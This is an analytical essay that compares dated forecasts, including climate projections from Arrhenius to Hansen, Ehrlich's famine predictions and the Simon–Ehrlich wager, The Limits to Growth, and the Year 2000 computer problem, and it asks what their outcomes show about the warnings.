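Hindsight distorts a dispute less when someone has written down in advance what will happen and by when. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass forecast that carbon dioxide from burning fuel would keep warming the climate for the rest of the century. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Both deadlines have passed, and the record shows that Plass was right and Ehrlich was wrong. Other people made similar forecasts with their own dates and numbers, so the comparison doesn't have to rest on one famous example from each side.

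### Carbon dioxide from Arrhenius to Keeling

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through easily but absorbs some of the infrared radiation by which the Earth loses heat. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6 °C. He mainly wanted to explain the ice ages, according to *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics. He thought doubling the gas would take about 3,000 years at the rate people were then burning coal, and he saw no harm in a warmer Sweden.

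Another Swede, Knut Ångström, soon seemed to have refuted Arrhenius. Ångström's assistant, Koch, sent infrared radiation through a 30-centimetre tube of carbon dioxide. When he removed a third of the gas, the amount of radiation that got through hardly changed. Carbon dioxide apparently already absorbed all the radiation it could, so adding more would make no difference, an argument known as the saturation objection. The objection was more persuasive because the air contains far more water vapour than carbon dioxide, and the two gases seemed to absorb the same wavelengths when measured with the instruments of the time.

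*A Saturated Gassy Argument* (Weart and Pierrehumbert, 2007) explains that Ångström was wrong to treat the atmosphere as a single sheet of glass, because it behaves like a stack of layers. Each layer absorbs radiation from below and emits its own, both upward and downward, until some of it reaches air thin enough to let it escape into space. With more carbon dioxide, the thin upper layers absorb more, so the heat has to escape from higher up, where the air is colder and radiates less. The Earth then gains more energy from the sun than it loses, and it warms until the two are equal again. This would happen even if the air near the ground absorbed all the radiation.

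A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height. If doubling carbon dioxide raises the average level from which heat escapes to space by 150 metres, the new level starts out about 1 °C colder than the old one, and everything below has to warm by about 1 °C to restore the balance. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so most estimates are higher.

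The measurements were also misleading. Koch reported that absorption had changed by no more than 0.4 percent, when it should have changed by about 1 percent. Even a 1 percent change matters because it accounts for the roughly 4 watts per square metre that doubling carbon dioxide adds to the Earth's energy balance. Later instruments showed that at low pressure carbon dioxide and water vapour each absorb in narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the lines of the two gases mostly do not overlap. There is also little water vapour high in the atmosphere.

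Arrhenius made several of these points in a long reply, which other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood. In 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated a warming of about 4 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but he published in a journal that few meteorologists read. As late as 1951 the American Meteorological Society's *Compendium of Meteorology* said that scientists had abandoned the theory because water vapour already absorbed the radiation that carbon dioxide would absorb. A standard reference work is good evidence of what meteorologists believed, but by Goldman's reasoning their agreement added little to the weight of Ångström's own opinion, because hardly anyone had worked through the physics independently.

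Guy Callendar, a steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, revived the idea. Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, estimated that burning fuel had added 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years, and that three quarters of it was still there. He calculated that the gas was warming the planet by 0.003 °C a year, about two-thirds of the warming he found in weather records, and that doubling the amount in the air would warm the planet by 2 °C. Perkowitz (2021), in *The climate-change outsider*, recounts that the leading meteorologist George Simpson called the link "rather a coincidence" and said that a non-expert could not properly appreciate how the circulation of the atmosphere affects the absorption of radiation.

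Callendar's critics also had better objections. The old measurements of carbon dioxide were unreliable, the oceans might absorb any excess, and he had ignored clouds and the heat that rising air carries upward. AIP judges that the critics reasoned well enough, and that most of the warming before 1940 was natural. *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert 2011) concludes that human influence rose above natural variation in the 1970s. So Callendar was right that carbon dioxide warms the climate, but he was wrong to think he had already detected that warming, much as Wegener was wrong to think that surveyors had detected Greenland moving. Callendar also assumed that emissions would stay constant, and he expected the warming to do good.

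Plass had better data on infrared absorption, thanks to military research, and an electronic computer that could calculate the radiation layer by layer. American Scientist's *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (2010), a reprint of one of his 1956 articles, gives his estimates of warming as 3.6 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide and 1.1 °C per century at the emissions of the day. Plass then proposed testing the main theories of climate change by the different temperature trends they implied for the rest of the century. The next few decades should be cooler if the sun's varying output controlled the climate, and only the carbon dioxide theory implied a continual rise.

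For about twenty years Plass's forecast seemed to be wrong, because the average temperature fell slightly between the 1940s and the 1970s. By 2000 he was clearly right about the direction of the change and roughly right about its size. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, compares his figures for the whole twentieth century with later ones from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the science. Plass gave a 30 percent rise in carbon dioxide and about 1 °C of warming, while the IPCC gave a 37 percent rise since pre-industrial times and about 0.7 °C. His accuracy was partly luck, because he had left out clouds and rising air and had calculated his rate of warming from constant emissions.

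Two objections remained after Plass's calculation, and new measurements answered both within a few years. The first was that the oceans would absorb the excess, as most scientists expected because the oceans hold some fifty times as much carbon as the air. In 1957 Roger Revelle and Hans Suess showed that the chemistry of seawater drives much of the added gas back out, so the surface layer can take up only about a tenth of what a simple calculation suggests. The deep ocean can hold far more, but water takes centuries to get there. The second objection was that nobody knew whether carbon dioxide was increasing. Charles David Keeling measured it with a new infrared instrument in Antarctica and on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, far from factories and forests. In 1960, with two years of Antarctic data, he reported that carbon dioxide was rising about as fast as it would if the oceans were not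 absorbing most industrial emissions. The level has risen from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to more than 425.

### When the warning stopped being dissent

In 1965 a panel of scientists advising President Johnson warned that by 2000 extra carbon dioxide might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate. Many specialists did not accept this warning. In 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg expected at worst 2 °C of warming over 400 years, and the climate historian Hubert Lamb called the effects of carbon dioxide doubtful. Other scientists thought that aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and industrial haze, would reflect enough sunlight to cool the Earth.

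People who distrust forecasts of warming often say that climate scientists in the 1970s agreed that an ice age was coming. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck checked this claim in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008) by searching journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 on how the climate would change over the following decades or century. They sorted the papers by whether they pointed to cooling, warming or neither, and counted how often other scientists had cited them by 1983. Comparing the papers published through 1974 with the later ones shows how opinion changed.

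| | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers, 1965 to 1974 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Papers, 1975 to 1979 | 2 | 10 | 31 |
| All papers | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| Citations of all papers | 325 | 424 | 2,043 |

These figures rule out a consensus on cooling at any time in the period. They are weaker evidence of a consensus on warming, because many of the papers made no forecast. Peterson and colleagues counted a paper as pointing to warming if it calculated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, because scientists generally accepted that the gas was increasing. They applied the same rule to aerosols and cooling. In the first ten years fewer than half of the papers pointed to warming, so it was common for a scientist to be unsure in 1972.

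In a 1977 survey, taken after a severe winter in the eastern United States, 24 prominent climatologists collectively leaned toward forecasting slight warming rather than cooling. The following year, James Hansen of NASA and colleagues tested a model of cooling by particles against the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung. The model reproduced the size and timing of the cooling, and they concluded that greenhouse gases had become the stronger influence. In 1979 a National Research Council panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would bring 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming, and did not mention cooling.

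It is reasonable to date the end of the dissent to that report, which came 41 years after Callendar's paper and 83 after Arrhenius's. This date applies only to the claim that more carbon dioxide would warm the climate. The claim that the warming had already begun stayed controversial for longer. When Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that it had, many of his colleagues thought he had gone too far. According to AIP, scientists announced in 2001 that they had unequivocally detected the warming, close to the date that Plass and Revelle had both expected.

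### Scoring the temperature projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched for every paper before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They set the rules for inclusion in advance rather than picking famous successes, so their study largely avoids the selection effect that spoils most lists of old forecasts.

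The comparison covered only the years after each projection was published, up to 2017 or the projection's final year. A projection passed if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference between its warming trend and the observed one. Ten of the 17 passed, and of the rest, four had projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection of this kind combines a guess about what people will emit with a calculation of how the climate will respond. To test the calculation alone, Hausfather and colleagues used the forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. They divided the warming by the change in forcing and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which has a forcing of about 3.7 watts:

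implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.6 °C of warming from an extra 1.2 watts per square metre of forcing. That is 0.5 °C per watt, or 1.85 °C for the 3.7 watts added by doubling carbon dioxide. If the real forcing rose by only 0.8 watts and the planet warmed by 0.4 °C, the real response was also 1.85 °C. The model projected 50% too much warming because its forcing was too high, but its estimate of how the climate responds to forcing was correct. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

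After the correction, five projections that had failed now passed, but a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell that had passed now failed. It had matched the observed temperatures almost perfectly because Mitchell assumed too little forcing and too strong a response, and the two errors cancelled. Two projections failed both tests. One of them came from a 1971 paper by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider, which was also among the seven cooling papers and which people still cite as evidence of the supposed ice-age consensus.

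The projections Hansen published in 1988 have caused the most argument. His middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, projected about 54 percent more warming than occurred. The forcing in it grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing, mostly because he expected too much methane and too much of the CFC family of gases, which governments restricted under the Montreal Protocol. Correcting for the difference in forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves an excess of about a fifth, which is within the margin of error, so a projection can be noticeably too warm and still count as consistent with observations.

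In a comment on Gavin Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected that Hansen's forecasts predicted too much warming. He is right that Hansen's 1988 forecast of temperatures in 2017 was too high. But a government deciding whether to limit emissions needs to know how much warming a given amount of gas will cause, and Hansen's model predicted that well. Correcting the forecasts afterwards for the actual forcing is fair because the modellers had published the forcing they assumed, or the gas concentrations needed to calculate it, along with the temperatures. Without those published figures, a later correction could be used to excuse any failed forecast.

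The study has other weaknesses that are harder to remove. Schmidt co-wrote it and works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections. The 17 projections are not all independent, since three are scenarios from one 1988 model. Scientists know the real forcing only roughly, mainly because of aerosols, and the wide margin of error makes it easier for a projection to pass the test. The test also covers only average surface temperature. Spencer argues in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* that models still fail to match the temperature of the air high above the tropics. That may be a real fault in the models, but it would not undo their success at predicting surface temperature, which was the subject of the original warning.

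The last few years have been much warmer than 2017. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reports a forecast by Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitoring service, that 2026 will be the second calendar year, after 2024, more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. November 2026 was the first month more than 2 °C above those levels, according to a data analysis in The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). An exceptionally strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, is adding to the heat, so single months and years are poor tests of a long-term trend. Estimates of the chance that 2026 will set a record differ. *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) gives it a 67 percent chance of passing 2024 on an average of six datasets, while Copernicus gives about 20 percent on its own dataset.

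Six of the 17 projections ended in 2000 or 2010, so later temperatures cannot change their scores. For the others, recent warmth brings the record closer to the projections that looked too hot in 2017. RealClimate's *2025 Updates* (2026) compared a smaller set of models with data through 2025 and found broadly similar results to the year before. A bigger revision would be needed if *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2026) is right that cooling by aerosols was still increasing between 1970 and 2005 and that the climate is highly sensitive. The actual forcing would then have been smaller than the study assumed, and some of the old models would have underestimated how strongly the climate responds.

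### Ehrlich's famine forecasts

Ehrlich studied butterflies at Stanford University and was little known to the public when *The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968. Its first sentence was "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The book sold more than 2 million copies, according to The Conversation.

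Ehrlich predicted the famine outright, giving its date and size and stating that no emergency programme could prevent it. Critics often quote other scenarios in the book as predictions, although Ehrlich labelled them as possibilities. He also wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. In a magazine interview in April 1970 he went further, saying that within ten years at least 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving to death. At the time, roughly 50 million people a year died from all causes.

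Famines since Ehrlich's book have killed far fewer people than he forecast. Econlib (2014) compares the forecast with a list of famines by the historian Cormac Ó Gráda. In the fifty years before the book, six famines each killed more than a million people. The worst he lists since then, in North Korea between 1995 and 2000, killed between 600,000 and a million. Some estimates for Bangladesh in 1974 are higher, at up to 1.5 million, but even high estimates of total famine deaths in the 1970s are in the millions, so Ehrlich was wrong by a factor of something like a hundred. Genetic Literacy Project (2026) cites an estimate from the research site Our World in Data that famines killed 1.1 million people in the whole of the 2010s, when the world had twice as many people as in 1968.

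The death rate fell in the 1970s. Food production grew faster than population, and food per person rose 26.5 percent in the forty years after *The Population Bomb*, according to *The Real Population Bomb*, published by CEI, an American free-market advocacy group. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, after farmers began planting the short, high-yielding varieties that the American agronomist Norman Borlaug had bred in Mexico. By the early 1980s the country was feeding the extra 200 million people. Women worldwide had about five children each in the late 1960s and have about 2.3 now.

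Ehrlich was right that population would keep growing rapidly. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* notes that the growth rates of the time correctly implied that China would have more than a billion people by 2000, and the world's population has grown from 3.5 billion in 1968 to over 8 billion. This counts against his argument, though, because the population grew about as expected and the famine he predicted did not come.

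Ehrlich later admitted that he had underestimated how quickly farmers would adopt the new crops, but said that lower birth rates, which he had called for, had helped to prevent famine. They may have helped in recent decades, but they cannot explain why the predicted famine did not come in the 1970s, because the world's population in 1980 was close to what demographers had projected in 1968. The possibility that people averted the famine by acting on his warning does not excuse the forecast either, because he had said that the famine would come whatever anyone did.

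Later editions of Ehrlich's book moved the famine to the 1980s, according to Cambridge University Press (2017). When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times called his forecasts premature. That description is inaccurate because famine deaths were falling, not rising toward the predicted level. The forecast of famine by a specific date has been refuted, but a vaguer claim, that a growing population will one day exceed what the Earth can feed, is unresolved and may remain so because it has no deadline.

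### Alarm among experts, and Julian Simon's dissent

Many responsible experts shared Ehrlich's alarm, although he now has a reputation as a crank whom sensible people ignored. Deseret News (2026) mentions similar books from 1958 and 1964. In *Famine 1975!* (1967) the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired American diplomat, argued that some countries were beyond help and that the United States should stop sending them food. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, treated population growth as one of the greatest obstacles to development, and in 1971 the US National Academy of Sciences published a long report on its dangers. Even Borlaug said, when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, that the new crops had only given humanity a breathing space of about three decades, and that their success would not last unless population growth slowed.

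Nobody seems to have polled the relevant specialists, so the extent of the agreement is uncertain. It was broadest among ecologists, agronomists and development officials, though most of them did not endorse numbers as high as Ehrlich's. Economists were more divided. The Danish economist Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that growing populations push farmers to invent more productive methods.

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Illinois, dissented from the consensus on overpopulation. He had worried about population growth himself in the 1960s, then changed his mind because the data showed no sign that countries with faster-growing populations became poorer. In a 1980 article in *Science* and in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), he argued that scarcity raises prices, which encourages people to find new supplies and substitutes, and that the resource usually ends up cheaper than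 before. He also argued that more people meant more inventors. In 1986 the National Research Council moved partway toward his view, concluding that slower population growth would help most poor countries, but only modestly.

Some governments did serious harm by acting on the false alarm about overpopulation. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials carried out about 8 million sterilisations in a single year, many of them by force, with encouragement from foreign donors who feared famine. Ehrlich did not cause this alone.

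### The wager on five metals

Simon offered to bet that the price of any raw material would fall. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted and chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On 29 September 1980 they bought, on paper, $200 worth of each. Ten years later, Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 after adjustment for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less. The group could lose at most $1,000, but there was no limit on what Simon could lose.

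During the decade the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and the real price of all five metals fell. The price of the basket fell about 58 percent, from $1,000 to $423.93 in 1980 dollars, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for the difference, $576.07. Simon's explanation fits some of what happened. Telephone companies began replacing copper with glass fibre, drinks makers switched from tin-plated cans to aluminium ones, and new nickel mines broke up a near-monopoly. But a cartel that had held up the price of tin also collapsed in 1985, and the bet started when prices were high after a decade of inflation and oil shocks.

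Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested how much the starting date mattered by rerunning the bet on price records going back to 1900. In *Luck or skill?* (2010), they reported that Ehrlich would have won in most of the ten-year periods. He might still have lost money overall, since a few steep price falls can outweigh many small rises. But if Ehrlich could usually win such a bet in a century when resources did not run out, the outcome is weak evidence about whether they will, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

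The wager on metal prices was also a poor substitute for the original dispute, which was about hunger. In 1995 Ehrlich and Schneider proposed a second bet on fifteen trends, including a prediction that 2002 to 2004 would be warmer on average than 1992 to 1994. Simon refused because they could not agree on what would count as things getting worse. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and compared their offer to betting on the condition of the track instead of the athletes' times. He would have lost on temperature and probably won on life expectancy.

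### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a different kind of claim from Ehrlich's book, though critics often group the two. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3, a computer model of how population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. They ran it under different assumptions and called the results scenarios, not predictions. In the "standard run", with no major change in policy, industry uses up the easily available resources and must use more and more of its output to extract the rest. Investment fails, and food production and population then fall during the twenty-first century. If resources are doubled, the collapse comes later and is caused by pollution. In other runs, people limit births and industrial growth early enough to avoid collapse.

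*The Limits to Growth* concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if the trends of 1972 continued. That period ends in 2072, so people who say that events have already refuted the book are mistaken. Many of them are thinking of a table showing how soon known reserves of various minerals would run out if use kept growing. The book did not offer this table as a forecast, because it assumed that more reserves would be discovered.

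Several researchers have compared the scenarios with later data. Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, found in 2008 that thirty years of data matched the standard run well and the more optimistic runs less well. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from a later version of the model. The closest fits were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a much milder decline. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit data up to 2022. The adjusted model still collapses from a shortage of resources, as in the standard run, but its peaks are somewhat higher and later.

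These comparisons cannot yet show whether collapse or continued growth lies ahead, because most of the scenarios rise together until about now. The two scenarios that best fit Herrington's data differ mainly in what happens next. The match through 2020 therefore confirms that population and industry grew, which Simon also expected. Nebel and colleagues fitted the model to past data, so its agreement with those data is expected and does not test a forecast. Measurement is also a problem, because nobody knows the total stock of usable resources, and researchers have to use a proxy such as carbon dioxide for the model's single "pollution" variable.

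Economists attacked the assumptions of the model in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) from the start. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that its forerunner used almost no data and left out prices. The same year, a group at the University of Sussex showed that the model no longer predicts collapse if technology for finding resources and controlling pollution keeps improving by a percent or two a year. The modellers replied that nobody can count on that rate of improvement lasting forever or coming in time. No one could measure the long-run rate in 1972, and the dispute over the book is still unresolved.

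### What the forecasters extrapolated

In 1972 the British meteorologist John Sawyer calculated what the added carbon dioxide would do and correctly predicted a temperature rise of 0.6 °C by 2000. Like the other successful projections, his did not extend the recent trend, which pointed slightly downward in the early 1970s and would have implied cooling. His calculation used properties of gases that laboratories had measured many times, so most of it had already been checked by quick tests.

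Ehrlich extended a trend. EBSCO describes his method as projecting current behaviour forward unchanged. His forecast depended on crop yields staying roughly the same, which there was already reason to doubt in 1968. Mexico had multiplied its wheat harvest, and Indian farmers were planting the same varieties.

Climate forecasters also went wrong where they relied on assumptions about human behaviour. Callendar and Plass assumed constant emissions. Hausfather and colleagues found that most later projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Hansen did not foresee how sharply governments would restrict CFCs. These errors changed how much warming was forecast, but not its direction, because even constant emissions raise the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, where much of it stays for centuries. An error about crop yields, by contrast, could turn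 the food shortage Ehrlich predicted into a surplus.

People also had much stronger reasons to respond to scarce food than to global warming. A shortage raises prices within months, farmers earn more by growing more, and a government that lets its citizens starve may lose power. Someone who burns coal benefits at once, while the harm falls mostly on other people decades later. Simon's argument about prices works well for wheat and copper but much less well for the atmosphere, which nobody owns or sells.

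Forecasts of the consequences of warming, such as failed harvests or deaths from heat, depend on how people adapt, as Ehrlich's did. Farmers can change crops and cities can install cooling, if they can afford to. These forecasts could therefore be wrong even though the temperature projections have been accurate.

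## The Year 2000 computer problem as a comparison between those who prepared and those who did not

Comparing people who responded to a warning with people who did not can help show what the response achieved. Before 1 January 2000, some governments and companies spent years repairing computers that could not handle the new date, while others did very little. Serious failures were rare in both groups. Many of the engineers who made the repairs believe they prevented a disaster, but their critics believe little would have gone wrong without the repairs.

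### Subtracting 65 from 00

Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. To find the age in 2000 of someone born in 1965, a program should calculate 2000 − 1965 = 35. With two digits, it calculated

00 − 65 = −65

A program that ignored the minus sign would treat the person as 65 and might start paying a pension. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera apparently had this fault in January 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) reports that the software treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and stopped the parents' family subsidy. Other programs sorted records into the wrong order or rejected goods and bank cards that expired in "00" as a century out of date.

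Storing years as two digits made sense in the 1960s, when a punched card held only 80 characters and storage was expensive. Programmers also expected new programs to replace theirs long before 2000. The most thorough repair was to expand every stored year to four digits. A cheaper one, called windowing, was to have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. The subtraction then gives 35 again, but the method fails for dates after 2019.

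### From Bemer to official acceptance

Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, helped create COBOL, the main programming language for business, and gave it a feature that let programmers use four-digit years. Most chose two digits, as did IBM, whose machines set the industry standard. Time's *The History And The Hype* credits Bemer with the earliest published warnings, in 1971 and 1979, and reports that they met only derision. But the 1971 article, *What's the Date?*, is mostly about how to order the year, month and day. It urges "extreme caution" with shortened years and never mentions the year 2000. In a later statement held by the Computer History Museum, Bemer dated the warning to 1979.

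Peter de Jager, a young Canadian computer operator at IBM, told a manager in 1977 that the company's banking system would not work in 2000, and Time reports that the manager laughed. In 1993 de Jager published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine Computerworld, which made the problem much more widely known. Specialists commonly knew of it by then. Thomas cites a British survey from May 1995 in which 70 percent of computing managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of organisations had done a full audit. De Jager was therefore arguing mainly with the people who controlled programmers' budgets.

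Auditors helped change those people's minds. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that, without proof that critical systems would keep working, the auditors could not approve their accounts. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs, and in May the leaders of the G8 countries discussed the problem at their summit. The dissenters were now the sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, who argued in newspaper articles in 1999 that the danger was much exaggerated.

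### Three claims with different verdicts

The most modest claim was that the fault existed and would produce errors. Bemer, de Jager and almost every programmer believed it, and Quiggin found it plausible for old mainframe computers. Errors had confirmed it well before 2000. Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* records that in 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota was invited to kindergarten because the software could not distinguish 1888 from 1988.

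A stronger claim was that the fault would cause serious disruption if nobody fixed it. De Jager (1997), in *You've got to be Kidding!*, described a world without air traffic, traffic lights or deliveries to shops unless programmers fixed their programs. John Koskinen, who led Clinton's council, said that without the work of the previous two years "the world as we knew it would end". Robert Bennett, the senator who chaired a special committee on the problem, was less sure. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes him as saying in June 1998 that he could not tell whether to expect a bump in the road or a worldwide recession.

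Some people, the best known being the Christian fundamentalist writer Gary North, claimed that society would break down whatever anyone did. Their argument relied heavily on embedded systems, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, which engineers often could not repair without replacing the equipment. Their prediction proved false within hours of midnight. This did not refute de Jager's claim, which was conditional, but people who remember the whole episode as one failed prophecy are usually thinking of North's version.

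### What the repairs cost and what failed

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected the main estimates of spending.

| Spending covered | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| US government and business | about $100 billion | Commerce Department |
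| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm |
| United States | $150 to $225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | A Newsweek journalist |

The estimates differ partly because no one had agreed on what to count. Some companies bought new computers that they would have bought later anyway. IDC later judged that the world had overspent by $70 billion, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That is about a fifth of IDC's estimate of total spending.

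The Senate committee listed hundreds of failures around the world, although it could not confirm each one or be certain that the date had caused it. Most were trivial. In Delaware 800 slot machines shut down, and in South Korea a court summoned people to appear in January 1900.

A few Year 2000 failures were serious. At the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, a program estimated each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, partly from her age. From January 2000 it got the ages wrong, and the hospital told about 150 women, most of them over 35, that their risk was low when it was high. Nobody noticed for four months. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

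At midnight Greenwich time, an American ground station lost the ability to process data from intelligence satellites for two and a half hours. For several days afterwards it could handle only a little data. Thomas attributes the outage to a faulty repair. It is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened without repairs, and it counts as harm the repairs caused. Faulty repairs also caused some smaller failures, such as the errors that a software update introduced into the Milwaukee telephone directory.

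### Why a quiet New Year proved little

The economist W. Brian Arthur wrote a parable about the Year 2000 problem for the website Edge. In Arthur (2000), *The last word on Y2K*, a German town fears that the year 1000 will bring rats and pays rat preventers a lot of money. No rats come, and the embarrassed city fathers demand to know what they paid for.

The averted-disaster problem arises whenever people act on a warning and no harm follows. If the danger was real and the response worked, there is no harm. If there was never any danger, there is no harm either. The likelihood ratio for the quiet outcome is

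P(no harm | real danger, people responded) / P(no harm | no danger)

If the response to a warning is effective, little damage is about equally likely whether or not the warning was sound, so the outcome barely changes the odds that it was. Scientists had at least measured part of the damage to the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol prevented the rest.

People who did not prepare provide much more evidence about whether a danger was real than people who did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real danger gives an unrepaired firm a 60 percent chance of a serious failure and a repaired firm a 3 percent chance, and that without the danger either has a 1 percent chance. If a repaired firm avoids serious failure, the likelihood ratio for a real danger is 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. For an unrepaired firm it is 0.40/0.99, or about 0.40. Ten repaired firms that avoid serious failure lower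 the odds of a real danger by less than a fifth, whereas ten unrepaired ones divide the odds by more than 8,000. This calculation assumes the firms are independent. If all ten run the same accounting program, they provide little more evidence than one firm.

### Italy, small firms and schools

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) argues against the spending mainly on the basis of this comparison. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of Eastern Europe and the developing world did almost nothing. In Britain, Taskforce 2000, a private body with semi-official standing, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American and Australian governments planned to withdraw all but essential embassy staff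 from some countries. These precautions reflected predictions of disruption in unprepared countries, and the predictions were wrong. Small businesses and schools that had ignored the problem also reopened in January with few difficulties.

Quiggin also thought that evidence from 1999 had already settled the question. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of all failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no one had reported a critical system failing in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This reasoning is stronger for accounting programs than for control equipment, which uses the calendar date and would not have reached 2000 until midnight on 31 December.

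Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted, and that organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they failed. They did not do this because managers could face a lawsuit if they left the computers alone and something went wrong, but could always justify overspending by saying that the repairs had worked. If that is right, the agreement among officials and companies by 1998 was weak evidence that the danger was serious, since many of them had reason to support repairs even if it was not.

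### How unprepared the unprepared were

Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy and other late starters benefited from work done elsewhere. Suppliers had corrected products sold worldwide, and multinational companies had repaired their foreign branches and pressed local utilities to do the same. Programmers had also built tools that found and fixed two-digit dates automatically. Thomas, who led international work on the problem at the consultancy Deloitte, reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and eventually a few cents. A country that started in 1999 could therefore do a lot of work quickly, and the Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much happened in the last two months of that year.

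Quiggin answered that borrowed tools should not have been enough if, as the official account held, safety required engineers to check vast numbers of individual devices. He added that if borrowing was enough, Australia should have waited and borrowed too. The second answer is a good criticism of Australia's spending but a weaker criticism of the world's, because somebody had to pay for the tools before anyone could borrow them.

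Defenders also say that other countries depended less on computers. This is plausible for poor countries, but Quiggin called it absurd for Italy and pointed out that countries with older machines should have suffered more. Spending figures also suggest that Italy did prepare to some extent. In 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how many digital systems a country has. But these figures cover only 1999, and the Americans had already done much of their work by then.

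Many late starters coped by putting extra staff on duty, switching to manual operation or setting their computers' clocks back to an earlier year. These workarounds explain the quiet outcome, but they also support Quiggin's recommendation to fix most faults as they appeared.

Many failures also probably went unreported. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described some there. Bennett said that people abroad were embarrassed about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Under-reporting makes the number of small faults, such as payroll errors, uncertain, but it does little to support the predictions of severe disruption, because a national power cut or the collapse of a bank would have been hard to hide.

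### Faults found in tests, and near misses

Tests avoid some of these difficulties because they show what an unrepaired system does. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility ran the same test in 1998, and its reactor shut down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Engineers had time to fix these faults before 2000.

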